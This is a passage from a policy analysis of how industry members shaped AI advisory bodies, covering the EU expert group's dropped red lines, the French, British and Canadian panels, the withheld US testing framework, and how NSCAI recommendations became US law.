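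An initial release in September ran to 132 pages but revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of another 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Those pages are the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 46 pages of messages to AI companies about trusted partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding them in the documents it reviewed in early November.

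The government's reasons for withholding the framework are open to question. It cited the national security exemption, which covers only classified information, although its own official had described the text as unclassified. It also cited the exemption for internal deliberations, which normally protects advice given before a decision, not the rules an agency applies afterward. Companies had already seen the text. Officials may have classified it later, or some passages may be sensitive, but then the government has to explain why it cannot black out those passages and release the rest.

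The records may become harder to obtain. FOIA covers the Commerce Department, which manages the reviews. But in November the White House asked staff at the department's testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If they report by telephone, there may be no record to request.

The table shows what FACA opens in each case and where else the public might look.

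| Body or activity | Notice and open meetings | Papers without a FOIA request | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI after June 2020 | Yes | Yes | FOIA |
| PCAST, full council | Yes | Yes | Report to Congress on its recommendations |
| PCAST subcommittee reporting only to the council | No | Generally not | Papers it passes to the council |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | FOIA requests to its leaders' agencies |
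| Separate talks with AI companies | No | No | FOIA, if an agency kept a record |
| Company accord | No | No | FOIA, if an agency has records |
| Testing framework | No | No | FOIA, refused in October 2026 |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | No | No | Its own publications |

### The case for closed rooms

Some advice on AI requires privacy. A committee cannot safely discuss in public how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a company will not describe an unreleased product in front of its competitors. The existing exemptions meet both needs by letting the agency close only the part of the meeting that deals with the sensitive material. Courts and inspectors can later check the minutes of the closed part.

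The same reasoning applies to the testing framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmarks but said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmarks. Trade secrets are an even weaker reason to withhold the framework's text, because competing companies read it in the same room. Trade secrets may justify withholding the names of trusted partners, which the government says it took from companies' confidential customer lists.

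Candour is harder to protect under FACA. Agencies cannot close a meeting just because members would speak more freely in private, and the Justice Department advised in 1988 that agencies generally cannot withhold a committee's own drafts as internal deliberations. A young researcher might hesitate to contradict a famous chief executive in public, or to admit that a safety test has failed. Private research sessions and subcommittees already give members some chance to speak candidly, but they also hide the stage at which a company's objection is most likely to change the text. The need for candour is a better argument for letting independent experts speak privately than for hiding what executives say about rules for their own companies.

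## How members shape the text of a recommendation

Members of an advisory body usually change a report while a few people are drafting it, before the public can read it, and seldom by winning a vote. Governments outside the United States have tried several ways of drafting advice on AI. The European Union used a large group that had to agree on a common text, France used a commission that included company founders, Britain used a single investor, and Canada used a task force whose members each wrote a separate memo. These methods give company members different amounts of control over the wording and leave very different evidence of how members used it.

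### Where the wording is settled

The mandate determines what kind of text members can write. If a government asks for voluntary guidelines, a member who wants a binding rule cannot get one. Large bodies then divide into working groups, and most members see a topic only after a few colleagues have framed it. Within each group, whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because a sentence stays in unless somebody objects to it.

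Staff combine the pieces and sort the comments, which can decide what the members discuss. The European Commission's expert group on AI, for example, closed a public consultation on February 1, 2019, and met to discuss the results on February 14. In those two weeks, somebody had to work through comments from more than 500 people and pick out the "major discussion points". A comment left off that list had little chance of reaching the whole group.

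The decision rule matters most near the end of drafting. A company needs allies to remove a sentence under majority voting, but it may only need to refuse to sign if the body works by consensus. The chair and the staff usually make the last edits, and their deadline gives them a reason to cut whatever still divides the members.

### Consensus among 52 experts in Brussels

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for two documents, a set of ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. A separate working group prepared each document. The guidelines were due in nine months, and Smuha (2019) reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members criticised this timetable. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so this is an insider's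 account, and mostly a sympathetic one.

*AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), presented at the European Parliament, counts 52 members, of whom 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers, including Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 56 members, of whom 26 represented business interests and only six represented civil society. The totals differ partly because EUobserver treats trade associations as business. In both counts, business was the largest group, with a little under half the seats.

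Some interests were represented more than once. The software company SAP had an employee in the group, belonged to a trade association with a seat, and had the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. The European Trade Union Confederation gained a seat only when one of its member unions gave one up. Internal documents obtained by EUobserver show that the Commission had at first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

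Members who sat in a personal capacity had to be independent and free of conflicts of interest. At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone declared such a tie.

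#### How the red lines disappeared

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The two held several workshops. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Bergmann's list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Bergmann's role shows that company employees do not all want the same text.

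Metzinger says that after several meetings Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to take out every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. By his account, industry representatives had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also told Klöver and Fanta that industry had the red lines removed. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, who declined their request for comment.

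The drafts confirm part of this story. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's note to clients, describes a leaked early version that listed red lines, meaning uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI published on December 18, 2018, lists "critical concerns" instead. These cover almost the same subjects as Metzinger's list, but the members state that they could not agree on how far these uses raise concerns. They also call for a balance between "what should and what can be done with AI", whereas the leaked version had ruled the uses out.

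The change therefore came before the public consultation, so public comments cannot explain it. The drafts don't show who asked for it, and the only accounts of that come from Metzinger and Pachl, who both lost the argument. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's view that industry uses ethical debate to delay regulation. But he was an outside academic who had helped Metzinger with passages that the group rejected, so his support adds little independent evidence.

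Metzinger also overstated the result when he told Klöver and Fanta that the final guidelines contained no non-negotiable principles. Under the guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and developers should not proceed with a system if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The group did delete the list of particular uses. That is still a large loss, because a company can easily tell whether it is scoring citizens but can argue for years about whether a product violates human dignity.

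#### A deletion that companies did not demand

The group also removed a section on long-term risks. The December draft had mentioned AI systems that might become conscious, make moral judgements of their own, or improve themselves without supervision until they no longer shared human values. It called these outcomes improbable but potentially very harmful. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw unless the group removed the section. Members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting, and the final version has only a footnote recording their disagreement.

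A panel can drop an important warning without industry influence. Neither Dignum nor Floridi represented a company. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had received money from Google and Microsoft, but he told EUobserver that funders had no influence on his work, and many researchers without such funding also thought these risks too speculative in 2019. By October 2026, however, the White House wanted a report from its own science advisers on three subjects, including the control of AI models.

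Smuha argues that consensus protected the guidelines because no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. This holds for adding text, but any member whose departure would embarrass the panel can demand a cut that most of the others oppose. Companies could make a strong threat to leave because the guidelines were voluntary and companies were supposed to apply them. Two well-known ethicists could too, because an ethics panel with so few ethicists would be embarrassed to lose any.

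The rules allowed Metzinger, like any other member, to refuse to sign and to publish a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. He seems to have thought a weak document better than none, since he called it "a compromise of which I am not proud" and also the best in the world on its subject. A signed dissent in April 2019 would have been much better evidence than interviews, and it might have shown who demanded what.

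Other members remember the process more favourably. Bonefeld-Dahl praised the group's diversity. Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of the Danish organisation DataEthics, writes in *A human centric approach to AI* that the members struck a balance and that the negotiation was a success, though she also wanted the selection of members and the interests behind the negotiation to be much more open. She and Smuha both find the picture of industry against civil society too simple. Smuha recalls that members did not divide along those lines on some of the most controversial points, but the examples Smuha gives are long-term risk and a principle about doing good, not the red lines.

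Companies lost some disputes. When Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused. Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna told EUobserver that the wording was fine but that Google's conduct had angered people.

#### What reached the AI Act

In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the group published its policy recommendations. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation. The document has more than 100 recommendations. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat in the group, lists a ban on the mass scoring of individuals first. The members also asked for "red lines", a term dropped from the guidelines, but left their definition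 to later discussions.

IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* notes that they paired these requests with a warning against excessive regulation. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now, a digital rights group with a member on the panel, welcomed the ban but complained that the overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible. Pachl later called the part on regulation "rather watered-down".

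In February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation without direct input from the group, whose members learned of it from the press. Metzinger and a colleague, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained about this in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. The group had proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics in its policy recommendations, but the Commission had ignored the idea. The two concluded that they and the group's few other ethicists had been a fig leaf.

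The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024. The table follows the four red lines from the first published draft to the Act.

| Use of AI | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Policy recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A concern, mainly when public authorities do it | Ban mass scoring | Bans harmful or unjustified social scoring, by companies too |
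| Identifying people by their faces | A concern without consent or a clear legal basis | Stronger limits on biometrics | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that hides what it is | People should be able to find out | Consider a rule that AI must identify itself | Requires disclosure in most cases |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a common position | Flagged as harmful | Outside the Act |

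Three of the four red lines thus became law in some form. The group's seven general requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, gained less legal force. The Commission used five of them in its 2021 proposal and explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were too vague for a legal act. *Recital 27* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists all seven but describes them as non-binding. Under *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

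The four questions about cause suggest that industry members softened the guidelines. The red lines were in an early draft, companies stood to gain from vaguer wording, the final text contains that wording, and a panel without companies would probably have kept at least the ban on scoring. The same questions suggest that the group had little influence on the Act. Softening the guidelines did not keep these limits out of the law, as the Act's prohibitions show. The group also deserves little credit for those prohibitions, because the scoring of citizens in China had already alarmed European politicians and the Parliament had voted on autonomous weapons in September 2018.

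Whether the group delayed regulation is harder to assess. Metzinger defines "ethics washing" as cultivating ethical debate to postpone or replace regulation, and the group did suspend its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. But only months after the guidelines appeared, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president. The group may have delayed legislation by a few months, but it did not dissuade the Commission from legislating.

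Companies also lobbied the Commission more directly. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes large technology companies pressing the Commission to let developers assess their own high-risk systems. The Act allows this for most such systems. European law on toys and machinery had long relied on self-assessment, so even here lobbyists may have been asking for something the Commission already favoured, but the rule is worth far more to companies than the words missing from a voluntary guideline.

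### Company founders on the French commission

French Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne launched a commission on AI in September 2023, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and the engineer Anne Bouverot. At least seven of its 15 members worked for companies or advised them. Arthur Mensch was chief executive of Mistral, France's leading developer of general-purpose models, which he had co-founded that spring. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral led research at Google. The other members included academics and an official of the CFDT, a trade union federation.

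The EU was then settling the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) points out that a few very large companies, and start-ups that depend on them, develop most of these models, so each rule would fall on few firms. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules on the models themselves. Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. Mistral and Meta both released models for anyone to download and had reason to like the French position.

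The connection between the commission's membership and that position is weak, because the commission's report came too late to shape the negotiations. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023. The commission handed its report to President Emmanuel Macron on March 13, 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act.

Members could still have influenced officials in private while the commission was sitting, but they did not need seats to do so. O had been in government with many of the people setting French policy, and Mistral was the company that ministers most wanted to protect from American competition. O had also publicly opposed the draft Act before the commission existed, as had the executives of many European companies in an open letter in June 2023. Most likely, the government had decided to back a national AI champion, and that decision shaped both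 France's position and the commission's membership.

The report, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, dealt mostly with money. Its 25 recommendations would have cost about €5 billion a year for five years, and one was a €10 billion fund to invest in AI companies. Mistral and its investors could expect to gain from such a fund.

The commission's effect on spending is uncertain. Macron had promised money for AI research and training centres in June 2023, three months before Borne appointed the commission's members, so it cannot have prompted much of the later spending on them. It is more likely to have influenced public investment through its proposal for a €10 billion fund. In February 2025 the public investment bank Bpifrance announced that it would put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. The matching amount may be a coincidence, since it is a round number, and the commission had wanted most of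 its fund to come from private sources. A disinterested panel would probably also have asked for more investment, as the mathematician Cédric Villani did in a 2018 report to the government, but it might have been less keen to put the money into companies instead of universities.

People outside the commission cannot take the analysis much further, because the report gives only the members' shared conclusions. It does not show what Mensch or LeCun proposed, what the others refused, or which paragraphs changed after a company objected. In the Brussels case, researchers can at least compare a leaked draft with the published one.

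### One adviser in London

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to raise economic growth. Clifford had helped organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and chaired a public agency that funds high-risk research. He was the plan's only author, and he counted as an industry member under the definition used for advisory bodies because he had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in very young technology companies, many of them in AI.

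A single author avoids the bargaining that weakened the European guidelines. The text can be specific because no other member can threaten to leave. But no other member can object to a passage either, so officials and ministers are the only check. In this case, they had chosen Clifford because they liked his approach.

British law has no close equivalent to section 208, the American criminal statute on conflicts of interest. An outside adviser normally declares interests to the department, and its officials decide what the adviser should stay out of. That can work for a grant to one start-up, but it is of little use for a plan covering all of AI policy, because an investor with stakes in many young AI companies has an interest in nearly every part of it. Officials could have asked Clifford to sell his holdings or chosen someone else. Otherwise, they had to rely on his judgement and their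 own.

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* made 50 recommendations when it came out on January 13, 2025, and the government agreed the same day to take all of them forward. Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities, to help carry out the plan.

The government's immediate acceptance of every recommendation is weaker evidence of Clifford's influence than it seems. The plan had been due in September 2024, so ministers had months to discuss it with him before the public saw it. They may have removed proposals they disliked or added some they already intended to announce. Because the department published the plan together with its full agreement, readers can't tell whether the plan shaped the government's position or the reverse.

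Three of the recommendations illustrate the difficulty:

- Clifford wanted at least twenty times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030. The previous government had already started to build such a resource after an independent review in 2023, so he mainly supplied a larger target.
- He wanted copyright rules on AI training at least as favourable to developers as the EU's. The government had opened a consultation with a similar preference in December 2024, a month before it published the plan but after it should have received a draft. From the outside it is impossible to say who persuaded whom.
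- He also proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to work with private companies and give Britain a stake in the most advanced AI. The government set it up and later promised it up to £500 million.

The new unit is the best evidence of Clifford's influence. It was unusual, it kept its name and purpose, and investors in British AI companies may gain more from it than their competitors abroad. Clifford had made his career as a venture capitalist, and a panel of academics and officials might not have proposed that the state act somewhat like one. His influence here does not amount to capture. It is too early to know how the unit's investments will do, but if they do well, taxpayers gain too.

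### Separate memos in Ottawa

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed a task force of more than two dozen people in September 2025 and gave them about a month. Each member took a theme, such as research, adoption by industry, infrastructure or public trust, consulted people in that field and wrote their own memo. Solomon did not ask for a joint report. Officials received the memos alongside thousands of public consultation responses, which they used AI models to help summarise. The officials then wrote the national strategy themselves.

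Civil society groups and academics objected in an open letter that the task force leaned too far towards industry and that a month was too short to consult the public. Some of them later organised their own consultation. The complaint about membership is weaker here than it would be against a body that votes, because members who write memos cannot outvote each other. But it still has some force, since officials who read ten memos in favour of faster adoption and one in favour of stricter privacy law may well conclude that experts mostly agree.

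The government published the memos in early 2026 and the strategy in June. According to *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026), the strategy's goals are faster adoption of AI, national champions, and infrastructure under Canadian control. It includes C$2.3 billion in spending and few details on new privacy rules.

Because the memos are separate, anyone can compare a member's proposal with the final strategy. Patrick Pichette, then a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia, recommended that Canada announce its intention to become the world's cheapest provider of safe data centre infrastructure. Ajay Agrawal, an economist who co-founded an AI investment fund, wanted ambitious "moonshot" projects that would lead to wider infrastructure. The strategy also promotes infrastructure. But Ottawa had set aside about C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024, well before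 Solomon appointed either man, and building capacity under national control is a different aim from being the cheapest provider. On this evidence, the two men reinforced an existing policy rather than originating it.

A disinterested panel would probably also have supported public computing, because university researchers had been asking for it, but it might have said more about privacy. That difference would be a good place to look for industry influence, and the memos make it possible to check. If several members called for strong privacy rules and officials left those rules out, the government made that decision. If the members had agreed on a joint report instead, a company member could have removed the call for those rules before officials read it.

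In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney named a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy develops. Pichette and Agrawal are members, although Pichette now runs the government's new Digital Transformation Agency. At least four members have founded or invested in companies that its advice could affect: Agrawal, Jordan Jacobs of the investment firm Radical Ventures, Michelle Zatlyn of the internet company Cloudflare, and Sanja Fidler, who left Nvidia to start an AI company. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies AI governance, provide expertise on safety. No member represents a union or a consumer group.

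Some members from outside industry also have money at stake, because they lead organisations that the council's advice could help. Canada and Germany have backed Bengio's non-profit laboratory, LawZero, with $300 million, and Valérie Pisano's research institute, Mila, has been negotiating new federal funding. Carney's office calls the council's advice independent. If the council writes joint reports, outsiders will find it harder to test that claim than they did with the task force.

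### Which method leaves the best record

The four methods leave outsiders with different texts to compare.

| Method | What the public can compare | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus group, European Union | Leaked draft, published draft, public comments, final text, AI Act | Who demanded each change |
| Commission with founders, France | Final report and later government measures | Drafts and each member's position |
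| One adviser, Britain | Plan and the government's response to each point | What changed before publication |
| Separate memos, Canada | Each member's memo and the strategy | How officials chose among the memos |

Canada's method leaves the best record because every proposal is published under a name before the government combines them. If a phrase or figure from an investor's memo appears in the strategy but in no earlier policy, a reader can find it in an afternoon. The memos don't show what members told ministers in conversation. A cautious executive might also leave the most self-serving request out of a public memo, but would then have no written proposal through which to shape the advice.

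The European drafts are better for studying deletions, because separate memos can show deletions only when officials choose among the memos. Much of the evidence from the drafts is available only by luck. If nobody had leaked the early draft, the public would have seen "critical concerns" from the start, and only members' recollections would have shown that these were once prohibitions.

Advice can be well recorded and still be poor if members do not have to defend it to one another. Members of the European group had to answer each other, and Google's representative learned in front of everyone that the other members would not accept his company's text. A Canadian member could claim in a memo that a safety rule was unworkable, and no other member had to read the memo or reply to it. Canadian officials had to find the weak arguments themselves, which is difficult for a government that asked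 for outside advice because it lacked expertise.

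## The National Security Commission on AI, from report to statute

An advisory body's influence is easiest to trace when it writes its proposals as bills. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) began doing this in March 2020, and some of its proposals became law within a year. Its 15 members included executives of Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google, and its chair, Eric Schmidt, had once run Google. Yet Congress readily adopted its advice on hiring and training, from which those companies had little to gain, and rejected some proposals that would have benefited them more.

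### The mandate and the 15 commissioners

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to create the commission in March 2018. Congress created it that August in section 1051 of the annual defence authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon, and set aside $10 million for it, according to AIwire's *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019). The commissioners had to recommend ways to advance AI for national security. NSCAI's *Preface* lists the subjects that section 1051 required them to examine, including competitiveness, research investment, training, military risks and ethics. Market power and consumer protection are not on the list. Any panel with this mandate would probably have asked for more AI and more public money for it.

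Members of Congress filled 12 of the seats and cabinet secretaries filled three, according to the list that NSCAI published.

| Commissioner | Main position | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, chair | Schmidt Futures; formerly Google | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work, vice chair | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
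| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | MLC Strategies; formerly a telecoms regulator | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
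| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Chair of a National Academies board on Army research | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
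| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud AI | Defense Secretary James Mattis |

At least six of the 15 commissioners came from industry: Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Louie and Moore. Inside Defense reported that Louie also sat on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin. Darby and Mark are borderline cases because their employers, In-Q-Tel and SRI, are non-profits, though In-Q-Tel invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies and SRI does research under government contracts. Republicans in Congress or members of President Trump's cabinet chose five of the six industry members. No commissioner came from a union or a civil liberties group.

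Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also competed in these years for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Their executives therefore had reason to block advice that favoured one supplier, but not advice that the government should buy more cloud computing.

### Who did the drafting

Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, had served under Work at the Pentagon and then as chief of staff to the national security adviser. NSCAI's *Staff List* names 29 people in research and analysis and two in legislative affairs. Bajraktari acknowledges in *Letter from the Executive Director* that government departments lent some of the staff, both civilian and military. The interested parties close to the text therefore included companies as well as the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which stood to gain money and authority from it.

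The commissioners divided the work among groups they called lines of effort. By March 2020 there were seven, covering research, military uses, the workforce, hardware, allies, ethics and foreign threats. Griffiths, a university president, chaired the workforce group, and Clyburn worked with her on the workforce and ethics.

During the vote on the final report, Horvitz told colleagues that he had abstained from work on relations between the government and the private sector to avoid an actual or apparent conflict of interest. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) mentions no similar abstention by the members from Amazon, Oracle or Google. Such an abstention is useful but limited, because a member who stays out of one chapter can still argue for the spending in the others.

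### What the final report asked for

The commissioners approved their final report on March 1, 2021. It has 16 chapters and about 750 pages, and names China more than 600 times, although Congress had not mentioned China when it created the commission. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022) quotes Paul Lekas, a former staff member, as saying the commission "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense". That is probably true of AI, but the Pentagon's 2018 strategy had already named China as a main competitor.

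The largest requests were for research and chips. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people, and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. They called the $40 billion "a modest down payment" and foresaw hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending. The $40 billion seems to combine two annual targets. The commissioners wanted to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and the American Institute of Physics reported a target of $8 billion for the Pentagon by 2025.

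Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, summarised the other proposals for Congress. The commissioners wanted:

- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president
- a university, the Digital Service Academy, to train technologists for the government
- easier immigration for highly skilled workers
- tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips
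- a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- more openness about the government's own use of AI, and redress for people it affects

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they considered it neither feasible nor in the country's interest. The last item on the list qualifies Winters's complaint that the commission made no specific recommendations to protect individuals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), a law firm's note, counts privacy and civil liberties among the report's priorities. But these safeguards covered the government's use of AI, and the commissioners proposed nothing comparable for the products their own companies sold to other customers.

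### From a memo to the defence acts

The commission sent Congress a memo in March 2020, before completing its final report. The President had recently submitted his budget request, and committees were preparing the defence act for fiscal 2021. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) has a funding table in one appendix and bill text in another, so a committee could copy a proposal into its bill instead of asking its own lawyers to write one.

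Whether a recommendation entered the bill depended on its timing as well as its wording. At the House Armed Services Committee's drafting session on July 1, Stefanik sponsored an amendment described in the amendment log of the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) as a "package of recommendations" from the commission. The log lists it in a bundle of amendments, and committees usually pass such bundles with little debate. The House passed its bill on July 21. The commission's second memo, with 35 more recommendations and about 20 pages of bill text the commission had drafted, arrived the next day. A committee staff member told Defense Daily that one of these proposals, a classified technology annex to the defence strategy, was not in that year's bill because it had come too late.

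The people who had set up the commission also helped put its advice into legislation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the record of a September 2020 hearing, shows that the House bill contained 11 provisions from the first memo. Stefanik sponsored them with Representative James Langevin, the Democratic chair of her subcommittee. Smith and Thornberry, the committee's two senior members, had each nominated a commissioner, and both supported the provisions. Langevin told Schmidt at the hearing, "You are an invaluable resource and we can't lose you." These lawmakers would probably have accepted much of the advice of any commission they had created.

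Most of the 11 provisions came from the workforce proposals, so the first ideas to advance were largely the work of a group led by a university president. These ideas dealt with matters such as how the Pentagon hires programmers.

The act for fiscal 2021 became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report. After the report, commissioners and staff spent six months helping the White House, Congress and the Pentagon carry out its recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Langevin and Stefanik offered another 11 amendments to the next year's bill, and the committee adopted them by voice vote, according to an announcement reproduced by Vote Smart. The commission closed on October 1, 2021.

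Section 247 of the fiscal 2022 act also required the defense secretary to tell congressional committees whether the Pentagon would adopt each recommendation that concerned it, and to supply either a plan or a reason for refusing, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Few advisory bodies get an answer to every point. But the replies went to the committees, so the public cannot count on seeing them.

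Drafting bills has since become standard advice for commissions. A memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) recommends turning proposals into draft legislation and hiring an executive director and staff who know Congress well.

#### How much became law

Published counts of the commission's successes vary widely. The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act, which ExecutiveGov reported as "over 19". Northrop counts 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission that were law by June 2022. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) repeats a claim by Wired that the commission's recommendations were in more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. That figure cannot be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year, but it may refer to bills or to separate clauses.

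Even the lowest count includes work the commission shared with others. The fiscal 2021 act contained a separate National AI Initiative Act, which required agreement from nearly 20 congressional committees, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020). Its sponsors on the House science committee had their own reasons to support AI research. The commission's former spokesperson told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress of that plan in June 2019, before the commission had published anything.

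### Eight recommendations and their fate

The eight proposals below include the most expensive ones, some that failed and some that would have cost technology companies money.

| Recommendation | Commissioners' firms that stood to gain | What Congress or the government did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Cloud companies, if researchers bought computing from them | Spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 | Four-fifths of that year's $16 billion target |
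| Build a shared computing resource for AI researchers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as possible suppliers | Ordered a plan in the fiscal 2021 act and opened a pilot in 2024 | A permanent resource on the scale proposed |
| Spend about $35 billion on chip manufacturing | None as chip manufacturers; all as buyers | Provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives in 2022 | Little |
| Admit more highly skilled immigrants | All the technology companies, as employers | Made small administrative changes | The main visa and green card reforms |
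| Buy commercial AI for the military faster | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and defence start-ups | Set up a purchasing pilot in the fiscal 2022 act | A general overhaul at that time |
| Restrict exports of chip-making machines, together with allies | None | Imposed controls in 2022; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 | Little |
| Add transparency and redress to the government's use of AI | None; suppliers could face more checks | Told the budget office in the fiscal 2023 act to consider the commission's work | A general right to redress |
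| Test military recruits' computational thinking | None | Included it in the fiscal 2021 act | Little |

The table omits two institutions that the commissioners wanted, the Digital Service Academy and the White House council under the vice president, because Congress never seems to have created them. The academy was a small item, at $40 million in the funding figures that Federal Budget IQ (2021) reproduced.

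The next table applies the four questions about cause to each proposal.

| Recommendation | Already on the agenda? | Did members' firms gain more than others? | Adopted in recognisable form? | Would a disinterested panel have agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | Yes | Doubtful | No | On more money, if not on the sum |
| Computing resource | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Chip manufacturing | Yes | Little | Yes, with a similar sum | Probably |
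| Skilled immigration | Yes | They would have | No | Probably |
| Military purchasing | Yes | Probably | In part | With more safeguards |
| Export controls | Yes | No | Mostly | Probably |
| Government use of AI | Yes | No | In part | It might have asked for more |
| Recruit test | Apparently not | No | Yes | Hard to say |

Research funding offers little evidence that the commission changed policy. President Trump's budget of February 2020 had already proposed doubling spending on civilian AI research by 2022, and in its first memo the commission mainly asked Congress to do so sooner. In 2021 the commission set a larger target of its own, which Congress ignored.

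The case of the computing resource is less clear. The March 2020 memo asked for a task force study and a pilot, and the government eventually produced both. But Stanford academics were campaigning for a national research cloud at about the same time, and a panel of university scientists would probably have wanted one too. Cloud companies might have expected to sell it computing time, but when the pilot opened, Amazon, Google and Microsoft contributed computing to it, perhaps in the hope of gaining customers later.

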